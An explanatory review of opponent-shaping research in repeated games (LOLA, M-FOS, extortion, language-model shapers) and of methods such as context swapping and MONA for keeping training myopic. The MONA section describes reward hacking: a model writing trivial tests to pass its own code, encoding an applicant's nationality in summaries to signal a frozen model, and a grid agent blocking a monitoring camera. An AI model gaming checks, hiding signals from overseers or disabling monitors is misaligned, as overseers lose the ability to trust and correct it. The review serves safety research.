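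The teacher uses policies from two pairs trained beforehand. One pair maximised the sum of both players' rewards, which produced a cooperative policy. In the other, each agent maximised its own reward, which produced a defecting policy. The teacher starts a game with the cooperative policy. After each move, it estimates how much more the partner will gain from that move than it would have from cooperating. Once the running total passes a threshold, the teacher switches to the defecting policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperating.

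In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, the partner gains 1 by defecting once and loses 1 in each round of punishment. Punishment starts a round later, so a partner with γ = 0.9 discounts the loss from one round to 0.9. The teacher therefore has to defect for two rounds to outweigh the gain (0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71). If γ = 0.6, the teacher has to defect for three.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the teacher in Coins, a game played on a small grid. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Against a partner that always cooperates, a player scores 109 points a game by taking every coin and 68 by cooperating. Against the teacher, it scores 32 by taking every coin and 65 by cooperating.

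Lerer and Peysakhovich then paired a new, selfish learner with each kind of partner. It learned to take every coin both when its partner always cooperated and when its partner always defected. With the teacher, it learned to cooperate, and both players scored more than when a defector replaced the teacher. This result comes from one game. They also tried a modified version of Pong, but their training algorithm was unstable when later rewards counted heavily enough for the punishment to matter.

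The teacher can't help a learner with γ = 0, because punishment starts one step after the defection at the earliest, and the learner gives that step no weight. Making the punishment longer or harsher changes nothing. The theorem behind the method leads to the same conclusion. It guarantees cooperation if, in every state, the value of mutual cooperation exceeds that of mutual defection by more than d/γ, where d is the most a partner can gain from a single defection. In the donation game, this condition is

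(b − c)/(1 − γ) > c/γ,

which simplifies to γ > c/b, the threshold for cooperating with tit-for-tat.

The teacher doesn't need to know how its partner learns, but its designers must know the partner's rewards and decide in advance that the teacher should reciprocate. A naive learner wouldn't discover reciprocity on its own, because its gradient doesn't account for its effect on what its co-player later learns.

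### Anticipating one learning step

Foerster and colleagues add that credit in learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA learner asks how well its policy will do after the co-player's parameters, θ₂, have moved by one naive update, so it tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

If the update is small, this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + η (∇₂V₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁.

The first part gives the naive gradient. In the second part, both factors depend on θ₁, so the product rule gives two terms. The term that comes from differentiating ∇₂V₂ is

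η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

and multiplying it by the learner's own step size, δ, gives the term that the naive update lacks. It measures how player 1 can redirect the co-player's next step. The remaining term measures how player 1's policy changes the value of a given step by the co-player. Foerster and colleagues drop it because they want the learner to concentrate on changing the direction of that step.

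In the earlier example, where player 1 cooperates with probability p = 0.8 after the co-player cooperates, the naive gradient in p is −0.5 and the extra term adds 2.4η. At η = 0.1, a LOLA learner would still lower p, but about half as fast as a naive learner. It would raise p only if η were above about 0.21. When co-players learn slowly, looking one learning step ahead may not be enough to make reciprocity worthwhile, even though looking many steps ahead would be.

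The exact version of LOLA uses the co-player's parameters and payoffs, and assumes that the co-player learns by the naive rule with a known step size. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the parameters from the co-player's past actions. In a coin-collecting game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA learners picked up were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, compared with about 60% when they estimated them.

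"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, each reduced by 2. The figures here add the 2 back. Two naive learners averaged 0.02 a round, while two LOLA learners averaged 0.94, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When the gradients were estimated from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged 0.83.

A selfish player also gains by switching to LOLA, whether its co-player learns naively or uses LOLA. In a separate comparison, a player facing a naive learner earned 0.01 with naive learning and 0.72 with LOLA. Against a LOLA learner, it earned 0.46 with naive learning and 0.96 with LOLA. An outer loop that scored individuals and matched them at random would therefore spread LOLA through a naive population. A player that anticipated a LOLA update from its co-player, instead of a naive one, did no better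 than LOLA, earning 0.83 against a LOLA learner.

When two LOLA learners play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each learner expects to shape the other without adapting itself. The mistake is harmless in the prisoner's dilemma but can lead to large losses in Chicken. In the version that Lu and colleagues used, a player that goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, and both lose 100 if neither swerves. LOLA learners tend to go straight to teach the other to swerve. This earned 0.94 against a naive learner, but two LOLA learners averaged −85.96 against each other.

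### Making the co-player's learning the game

Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), the method of Lu and colleagues, looks much further ahead. It sets up an outer game in which each move is the choice of a policy for one entire episode of the ordinary game:

1. The shaper looks at the policies that both players used in the last episode and chooses its own policy for the next one.
2. The players play the episode, and the shaper's payoff becomes its reward in the outer game.
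3. The co-player updates its policy by its own learning rule.
4. After 100 episodes, the outer loop adjusts how the shaper chooses its policies, so as to raise its total reward. Training then starts again with a new co-player.

*Leading the Pack* (2023) explains that in this family of methods, the co-player learns after every episode, while the shaper's parameters change only after a complete trial. The inner loop is therefore the co-player's learning, and the outer loop trains the shaper to take advantage of the co-player's short-sighted updates. In population-based training, by contrast, the outer loop corrects the short-sighted updates of the learner it selects.

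M-FOS doesn't need access to the co-player's learning rule or rewards. In simple repeated games, the shaper observes the co-player's current policy, and in the coin game it observes only the previous episode's play. But it must train many times against co-players that start learning from scratch, which would be hard to arrange in a market with one established rival.

Lu and colleagues trained each combination of methods together in the prisoner's dilemma. The table again adds 2 to their payoffs.

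| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA | Naive | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS | Naive | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Against a naive learner, LOLA improves both players' payoffs, while M-FOS leaves the naive learner worse off than under mutual defection. M-FOS optimizes over a much longer horizon than LOLA, but only for its own payoffs, and the longer horizon has made it better at exploitation.

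### How a shaper exploits a naive learner

M-FOS learned a form of extortion, making cooperation worthwhile for the co-player while keeping most of the gains. Player 1 in the LOLA example already has such a strategy. If it cooperates with probability p after cooperation and never after defection, and the co-player cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, the average payoffs are

- (2 − p)x for player 1
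- (2p − 1)x for the co-player.

At p = 0.8, player 1 always gets twice as much as the co-player. The co-player still does best by cooperating in every round, which gives 0.6 to the co-player and 1.2 to player 1. At p = 0.6, full cooperation gives 0.2 to the co-player and 1.4 to player 1.

The co-player also learns to cooperate more slowly under harsher extortion. Suppose it starts at x = 0 and adjusts x with a learning rate of 0.1. Against tit-for-tat (p = 1), its payoff rises by 1 per unit of x, so it reaches full cooperation in 10 updates. Against p = 0.6, its payoff rises by only 0.2 per unit of x, so it needs 50 updates. A shaper therefore does best to be generous at first and harsh later. Lu and colleagues observed this pattern in M-FOS, which played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between extortion and outright defection.

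The periods of defection explain how the naive learner's average payoff fell below zero. A player that always defects can't get less than 0, but a gradient learner that has learned to cooperate needs several updates to stop, and it loses points in the meantime. Learning faster would only partly protect it. M-FOS still earned 1.29, using a strategy close to standard extortion, when the co-player could see the shaper's next policy and compute a near-best response. A selfish co-player with perfect foresight will cooperate whenever that leaves it even slightly better off than defecting. The students in McAvoy's data who withheld cooperation from the extortionate program would presumably have been harder to exploit.

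Lu and colleagues also report that M-FOS exploits LOLA, but it did so only when they trained it with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and randomly alters the best of many candidate shapers. M-FOS then earned 1.27 while LOLA earned −0.09. When they trained M-FOS by policy gradient instead, the two cooperated almost fully, with payoffs of 0.97 and 0.98. Their main table lists only the better of the two results for M-FOS, so it omits the cooperative outcome.

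### Giving an action credit for what it teaches

Co-players usually learn from many games at once, which makes shaping harder to learn. If a co-player averages its updates over B parallel games, an action in one game has only about 1/B as much influence on the next update as it would if the co-player learned from that game alone. The update then changes how the co-player acts in all B games.

Suppose B is 100, and cooperating at some step lowers the shaper's payoff in the current episode by 1 but, through the co-player's update, raises its later payoff by 0.02 in every game. The later gain totals 2 across the 100 games, so cooperating is worthwhile. But an update that followed each game separately would compare the loss of 1 with a later gain of only 0.02.

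Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derive a policy gradient that does this accounting correctly. Each action gets credit for

(1/B) × (the rest of this episode's reward in the same game + all later episodes' rewards in every game).

They prove that this gives the right gradient on average. According to their analysis, M-FOS puts too much weight on the current episode, so it can lose the benefit of shaping.

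Their method also needs less information. The agent has a single policy that takes in the history of many consecutive episodes. This history contains evidence of how the co-player has been learning, so the agent doesn't need to see the co-player's parameters or learning rule. The method requires only that the co-player's learning rule stay the same during training.

Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a harder game where cooperation requires a coordinated series of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation emerged when the training population contained both naive learners and other learning-aware agents. The agents had an incentive to extort the naive learners rather than simply defect, and they then learned to cooperate when they met other extortionate agents.

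### Why two extortioners may come to cooperate

The formulas for reactive strategies make that last step, which sounds paradoxical, easier to follow. An extortioner with p = 0.8 and q = 0 has a degree of reciprocity of 0.8, well above the threshold of ½, so its co-player has a reason to cooperate more. When two extortioners like this meet, each has that reason, and neither gets the unconditional cooperation that extortion is meant to extract.

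If both follow their ordinary gradients with a learning rate of 0.1, their strategies change as follows:

| Updates | p | q | Payoff per round to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

At first they are stuck, since neither cooperates after a defection. Each then gains by forgiving some defections, and within eight updates both cooperate in every round. The same naive updates drove two learners with r = 0.3 into permanent defection. The outcome differs here because learning to extort has already made both players reciprocal.

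The argument fails if the extortioners are too harsh. With small updates, two extortioners in this model reach full cooperation only if p starts above about 0.65. If p starts at 0.6, forgiveness lowers their reciprocity to ½ before they cooperate often enough to raise p. They then settle at cooperating in about 24% of rounds each. Mutual extortion therefore tends to produce cooperation only if each side offers the other a reasonable share.

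### Adapting within a single game

All these methods give one player a special role or build in assumptions about the other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning could produce the same result without either. They made each agent both a fast learner and a slow learner. Within a game, the agent's neural network can change its behaviour in response to what it has seen so far while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Between games, training changes the weights.

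The agents were small recurrent networks, which keep a running memory of the game. They played 100-round games with the usual payoffs of b = 2 and c = 1. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed player that responded to both players' last moves. The fixed player had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the last round, all set to random numbers between 0 and 1. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

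Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was a standard policy-gradient method with γ = 0.99. In the other, the network learned to predict the next action, observation and reward, and the agent used these predictions to simulate the 15 rounds after each possible move. It then shifted its policy towards the move with the better simulated result. This second method started with 200,000 recorded games between random fixed players, then retrained the network 30 times, adding 20,000 new games each time.

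With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, in averages over ten runs. Two changes to the design led to mutual defection instead:

- In one test, the agents learned at the start of each game whether their partner was a learner and, if it was a fixed player, its exact strategy.
- In the other, they trained only with another learning agent and never met the fixed players.

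In the identity test, more information made both players worse off. An agent that knows its partner is a learner doesn't have to work out how that partner behaves, so it can settle on always defecting against learners. Without the label, it has to try different actions and respond to the results, and another agent can influence those responses.

For the prediction-based method, removing the fixed players is slightly weaker evidence that varied partners matter, because Weis and colleagues also replaced its initial data with games of random moves. The policy-gradient agents had no such initial data and still ended in defection, so varied partners do seem to matter. It is less clear what the variety contributes, because the fixed players include some reciprocators and the agents may learn to cooperate directly from them. Training against varied players who never reciprocate would help test this.

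### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues then reproduced the proposed mechanism one stage at a time. Varied partners were enough to produce fast adaptation, since an agent trained only with the random fixed players learned to identify its partner's strategy and move to the best response within a game.

Weis and colleagues next froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent, the extortioner, against it. The frozen agent still adapted within each game, and the extortioner learned to exploit this by steering it into cooperating on unequal terms. With the prediction-based method, the extortioner earned about 0.9 a round, less than the 1 from full mutual cooperation but more than its victim earned. The policy-gradient extortioner earned about 1.25. Weis and colleagues suggest that it had either an easier victim or a better strategy, and its irregular play looked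 more like a complicated trick than ordinary extortion.

Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and the weight updates reinforced this shift from game to game. The prediction-based agents ended up cooperating. The policy-gradient agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs later fell back into mutual defection.

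The full experiment showed signs of the same sequence. Partway through training, agents tried to extort each other early in a game and cooperated more as it went on. When they identified a fixed partner that did not behave like tit-for-tat, they mostly defected.

This is good evidence that one network can act as both the naive learner and the shaper. The result still depends on two timescales, with adaptation during a game as the inner loop and weight updates as the outer one. It also depends on a long horizon, since an agent trained with γ = 0 would have no reason to adapt to its partner or to shape it. Weis and colleagues argue that large models trained on varied data could learn to cooperate in the same way. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment used small networks and one game, and the relapses under the more standard training method suggest the result may not carry over easily.

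### Language models trained on repeated games

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that common reinforcement learning methods for language models treat each response as an independent episode with its own immediate reward. If each response is one move in a repeated game, this amounts to γ = 0, which would remove the incentive for reciprocity. They had to write their own version of the training algorithm because the standard software package supported only single-response episodes.

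They trained pairs of copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, to play several repeated games. This changed the models' weights, unlike the prompt test by Jung and colleagues. The model gave its move as a single token, without written reasoning. In the baseline, both models were naive learners. Each saw a description of the game and the last round's moves, and updated after every 20-round episode to raise its own total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, they learned to defect and earned 1 a round, the payoff for mutual defection in that version, so counting the payoffs from all 20 rounds was not enough to produce cooperation.

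Garcia Segura and colleagues then replaced one of the models with a shaper. The shaper updated once every five episodes and was trained to maximise its total payoff over all five, while its partner updated after every episode. Its prompt also included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, which let it track changes in its partner's behaviour. Over five runs, the shapers learned to steer naive partners into exploitable positions in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. In the Stag Hunt and a more cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping improved the pair's joint results.

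The experiment shows that a language model can learn to shape another model through play alone, over as few as five updates. But the shaper differed from the baseline in both memory and horizon, so giving a naive learner the same running count would help show which difference matters more. The experiment also does not show how models that reason before acting would respond to the same training, because each move was a single token.

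### When shaping leads to cooperation

The main objection to opponent shaping is that it may only produce better exploiters. Results against naive learners, in both small networks and language models, support this objection. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that M-FOS generally exploits naive learners, while two shapers reciprocate with each other.

Selection might then eliminate the naive learners. In the M-FOS table, a shaper earns more than a naive learner whether the partner is a naive learner (1.49 versus 0.02) or a shaper (0.99 versus −0.14). An outer loop that scores individuals would therefore spread shapers even under random matching, and a population of only shapers would earn almost the full cooperative payoff. This calculation assumes that the same shaper can exploit naive learners and cooperate with other shapers. Lu and colleagues trained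 a separate shaper for each kind of partner, so their results don't show that one shaper can do both.

Two shapers also don't cooperate automatically. Lu and colleagues warn that if both learn at the same time, the result is unstable and depends heavily on where they start. They therefore first paired each shaper only with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other shapers. The later studies also mixed simpler partners with learning agents. In each case, the agents could discover that influencing a partner increases their own reward before they faced one trying to influence them.

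The order in which players commit can also matter. In Chicken, LOLA usually committed to going straight after its first update, and M-FOS, which had to start from a random policy, could only give way. M-FOS averaged −0.94 and LOLA 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its first policy, it earned 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. In this game the player that commits first gains at the other's expense, so a longer horizon mainly makes being first more valuable.

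Designers who want to avoid exploitation can have the shaper maximise the players' total payoff, as the planner of Baumann and colleagues does. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a shaper would have no reason to extort, because each time it defected, the total would fall by b − c.

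## Keeping an outer loop from undoing intended myopia

When designers make a system myopic on purpose, the outer selection that restores cooperation in a social dilemma is a fault. Krueger and colleagues built the past-self game to detect it.

### Why a designer may want a short horizon

Suppose a news recommender earns a point whenever it correctly predicts which article a reader will click. The publisher wants it to predict better without making readers more predictable. It can show one reader article A, with a 60% chance of a correct prediction, or article B, with a 55% chance. Showing B also narrows the reader's interests, which raises the chance of a correct prediction by 1 percentage point on every later visit. A per-step learner learns to show A. But an outer loop that adds up the points from ten visits selects for showing B, because B yields 0.05 fewer expected points on the first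 visit and 0.09 more over the other nine.

The publisher could penalize the recommender for changing readers, but Krueger and colleagues think it is impractical to list every unwanted way of doing so and set a penalty for each. A penalty would also give the recommender a reason to keep readers as they are, even when a good argument would have changed their minds. If the incentive stays hidden, the recommender has no reason to push readers either way. The same concern applies to any system that learns from human ratings, since it could raise its ratings by changing what the raters want.

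Some systems that influence their own data do not need a short horizon. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make its own predictions false by prompting drivers to avoid the collision.

Developers often hide such incentives by training on recorded data, because a recommender can't change behavior that has already been recorded. Krueger and colleagues call this approach brittle if the developers don't know why it works. A publisher might, for instance, unintentionally add an outer loop if it began retraining its recommender every week on new clicks and kept whichever version had predicted best over the past month.

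### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a defence called context swapping, which separates each learner from the later results of its own actions:

1. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment.
2. Each learner acts once and collects its reward.
3. All the learners move on to another copy in a fixed rotation, leaving behind whatever changes they caused.
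4. After T steps, the outer loop scores each learner on the rewards it collected along the way.

The table shows how this works in the past-self game with two learners, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The last action in both copies was cooperation.

| Step | Cooperator, no swapping | Defector, no swapping | Cooperator, swapping | Defector, swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
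| 2 | 0 | −½ | −1 | ½ |
| 3 | 0 | −½ | −1 | ½ |
| 4 | 0 | −½ | −1 | ½ |
| Total | 0 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

Without swapping, the defector's earlier defections lower its own later rewards, so it falls behind. With swapping, the cooperator keeps moving into the environment where the defector has just defected, while the defector benefits from the cooperator's last action. An outer loop that compares the two will then copy the defector.

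The pair's combined total is −1 either way. Swapping changes who receives the value of cooperation, which lowers the assortment from 1 to −1, but it doesn't change the value itself. It therefore wouldn't protect against an outer loop that scored the learners as a group.

Two copies are enough here because an action affects only the next reward. Where effects last longer, a learner could return to a copy it had changed earlier and collect the benefit. Krueger and colleagues therefore recommend having more learners than steps in the interval, so that no learner visits the same copy twice before the outer loop acts. They also assume that the copies don't influence one another, which would be hard to arrange for real readers because they share articles with each other.

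In both toy tests, swapping brought the unwanted behaviour down almost to its level without an outer loop, except in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and T = 1, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also kept Q-learners with γ = 0 from ever cooperating more than half the time.

Ten learners are more than enough for an interval of one step, so the 20% must have another cause. The population may become too uniform. At T = 1, population-based training (PBT) overwrites two of the ten learners at every step, so copies of one learner could soon fill the population. If that learner cooperated, each agent would move into a copy of the environment that another cooperator had just left, and swapping would make little difference until the inner loop pushed them all towards defection.

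Context swapping failed in the recommender simulation. Under PBT, users changed about as fast and as far with swapping as without it, although the 20 recommenders outnumbered the ten steps in the interval. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the user populations drift apart, so a good recommendation in one copy of the environment may be a bad one in the next. Without PBT, swapping mainly made learning worse.

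Alternatively, swapping may have removed the incentive to change users, and users changed just as much because the incentive hadn't caused the extra change. That would fit the simpler explanation that PBT just made the recommenders accurate sooner. The disruption to learning makes it hard to tell which explanation is right.

### Replacing later reward with a forecast

Context swapping hides all long-run effects, including those a designer would want a system to consider. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a more selective method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, training favours the action that maximises

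immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Rewards from later steps never enter the update.

Approval works like the bonus for cooperation that outer selection could add in the past-self game, except that a person decides which distant effects deserve credit. An overseer of the news recommender could approve of informative articles and give no credit for making readers predictable.

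The method targets reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well but the designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish hacks that work in a single step from those that need several, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the gap. They prove that under MONA an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by misleading the person who gives it. MONA therefore doesn't prevent single-step hacks, though these should be easier to notice.

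Filan (2025) raised a related objection in a podcast interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper. An overseer who judges the first paragraph of a book has to imagine how the rest will go. If the overseer imagines a harmful book and mistakes it for a good one, approval will reward the first step towards it, and myopic updates won't correct the overseer's mistake.

### Tests with language models and a grid world

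Two of the experiments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct but wasn't told to check how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also reinforced the earlier test-writing, so the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, the model got a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

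It isn't obvious why MONA avoided the trivial tests, since they were correct too. When Filan asked about this, Lindner said that the rating model probably favoured thorough tests even without being told to, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA removes the extra incentive to write easy tests, but the incentive to write good ones has to come from elsewhere.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the wording, for instance by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. This made its decisions more accurate than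 they could have been without that information. Changing the stated nationality greatly reduced this model's accuracy but made no difference to the model trained with MONA. The result is good evidence that MONA prevented the hidden signalling, although it comes from artificial data and five training runs per method.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the loan decision and used the outcome as the approval for the rewritten text. The model in training then learned to signal nationality to the frozen one through the tone of its summary. Basing approval on outcomes makes the later reward part of the training incentive again, and at the extreme it turns MONA into ordinary reinforcement learning. Even a forecast by a better predictor could have this effect. Traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden signal and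 correctly forecast a high score without reporting it.

In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, but a camera ended the game after the first box. The agent could push in two boxes by blocking the camera. The researchers based approval on how much reward a well-behaved agent would earn from each position onward, so blocking the camera earned no extra approval. The agent pushed in one box, as intended, when its optimisation horizon was one step, but it learned to block the camera when the horizon was long enough.

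Adding random errors to the approval made the agent less competent at short horizons. Longer horizons made up for this, and some were still too short for the agent to block the camera. In the interview, Lindner gave about five to 15 steps as an example. But he considers random noise a fairly mild test, because a real overseer's errors may be systematic and could accidentally reward the first step of a hack.

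A fourth experiment came closest to a repeated social dilemma. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. If they took turns winning, both could buy at very low prices. Farquhar and colleagues expected agents trained on one auction at a time to bid up to their limits, and agents trained on the whole series to collude. The first group did as expected. The second group experimented with collusion, at times signalling their limits through their opening bids, but then returned to competitive bidding. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the learning setup and call the result inconclusive. Because collusion didn't last even among agents trained on the whole series, the experiment doesn't show that myopia prevents it.

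### What the short horizon costs

An agent trained with MONA won't learn plans that its overseer doesn't understand, whether they are harmful or brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder, and that an overseer would not have approved. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, in which developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking. They proposed it for much more capable systems.

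The loss is limited if approval equals the future reward that an expert would collect after each action. MONA then does at least as well as the expert, and with a perfect expert it finds the best possible policy. Both guarantees assume perfect optimisation and exact approval.

Lengthening an agent's horizon slightly can reduce its performance. Suppose one route brings rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another brings −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the first route and ends up with 91, while an agent that counts the first two compares −9 with 9, takes the second route and ends up with −91. Farquhar and colleagues use an example like this to explain why they can't prove that shortening the horizon steadily trades performance for safety.

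MONA may reduce performance on the intended task much more when the overseer is a learned model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, first confirmed the original contrast using data released by Farquhar's team. Ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with exact approval eliminated it and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers, one estimating the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of hacking. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

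That is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at most tasks has few opportunities to cheat. It is also weak evidence that learned approval hurts performance, because the best agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single run. Longer training could produce either a competent agent or one that blocks the camera.

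### Outer loops around a myopic learner

MONA changes the inner loop, so an outer loop could still reward long-run results. In the programming experiment, the models that wrote trivial tests had higher measured reward. A developer who trained some models with MONA and some without it, then kept the one with the highest reward, would choose a model that cheats. None of the MONA experiments tested a population-based outer loop of this kind.

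Carlsmith discusses outer loops that reward results across training episodes, and notes that this selection may be much weaker than gradient descent. In the past-self game, 2,000 updates can remove almost all cooperation, so a developer who chose only among finished agents would have almost no cooperation to select for. Population-based training (PBT) restored cooperation by selecting repeatedly during training.

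Weak selection could matter more where the training updates don't oppose it. If a rater checked only whether tests were correct, trivial and thorough tests would earn the same approval, and MONA's updates would favour neither. A developer who then kept the model whose code passed the most of its own tests would tend to select models that write trivial ones. Even a few such choices could have an effect, particularly if each new model started from the last one chosen.

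Published work documents several kinds of outer loop. Jaderberg and colleagues used PBT to train translation and game-playing systems, and Lu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to train opponent shapers. Heath compared runs with different approval methods, horizons and training budgets, then reported the best. Farquhar and colleagues say developers mostly deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward. This is also an outer loop, because it slowly adjusts learners based on their results. Short-horizon training is in use too. Lindner considers the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to be essentially MONA already, since people typically rate one response at a time.

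The effect of these outer loops on a model's incentives is much less certain. Repeated corrections could favour hacks that nobody notices. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar risk when they compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. But none of these studies shows that choosing settings or finished models has given a commercial system a long-run incentive that its updates lacked. Camera Dropbox would be a good place to test for the effect, because its code is public and a researcher can count how often agents block the camera. The test could compare MONA agents trained without selection to MONA agents trained under PBT that scores them on total reward.

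Until someone runs such a test, the cautious course is to leave total reward out of the selection as well as the updates. A developer could instead select models by their approval scores, or by separate tests that the models didn't help write. Approval scores would still reflect the overseer's mistakes, and separate tests are hardest to obtain for tasks whose results people can't reliably judge, which are the tasks where MONA would be most useful.
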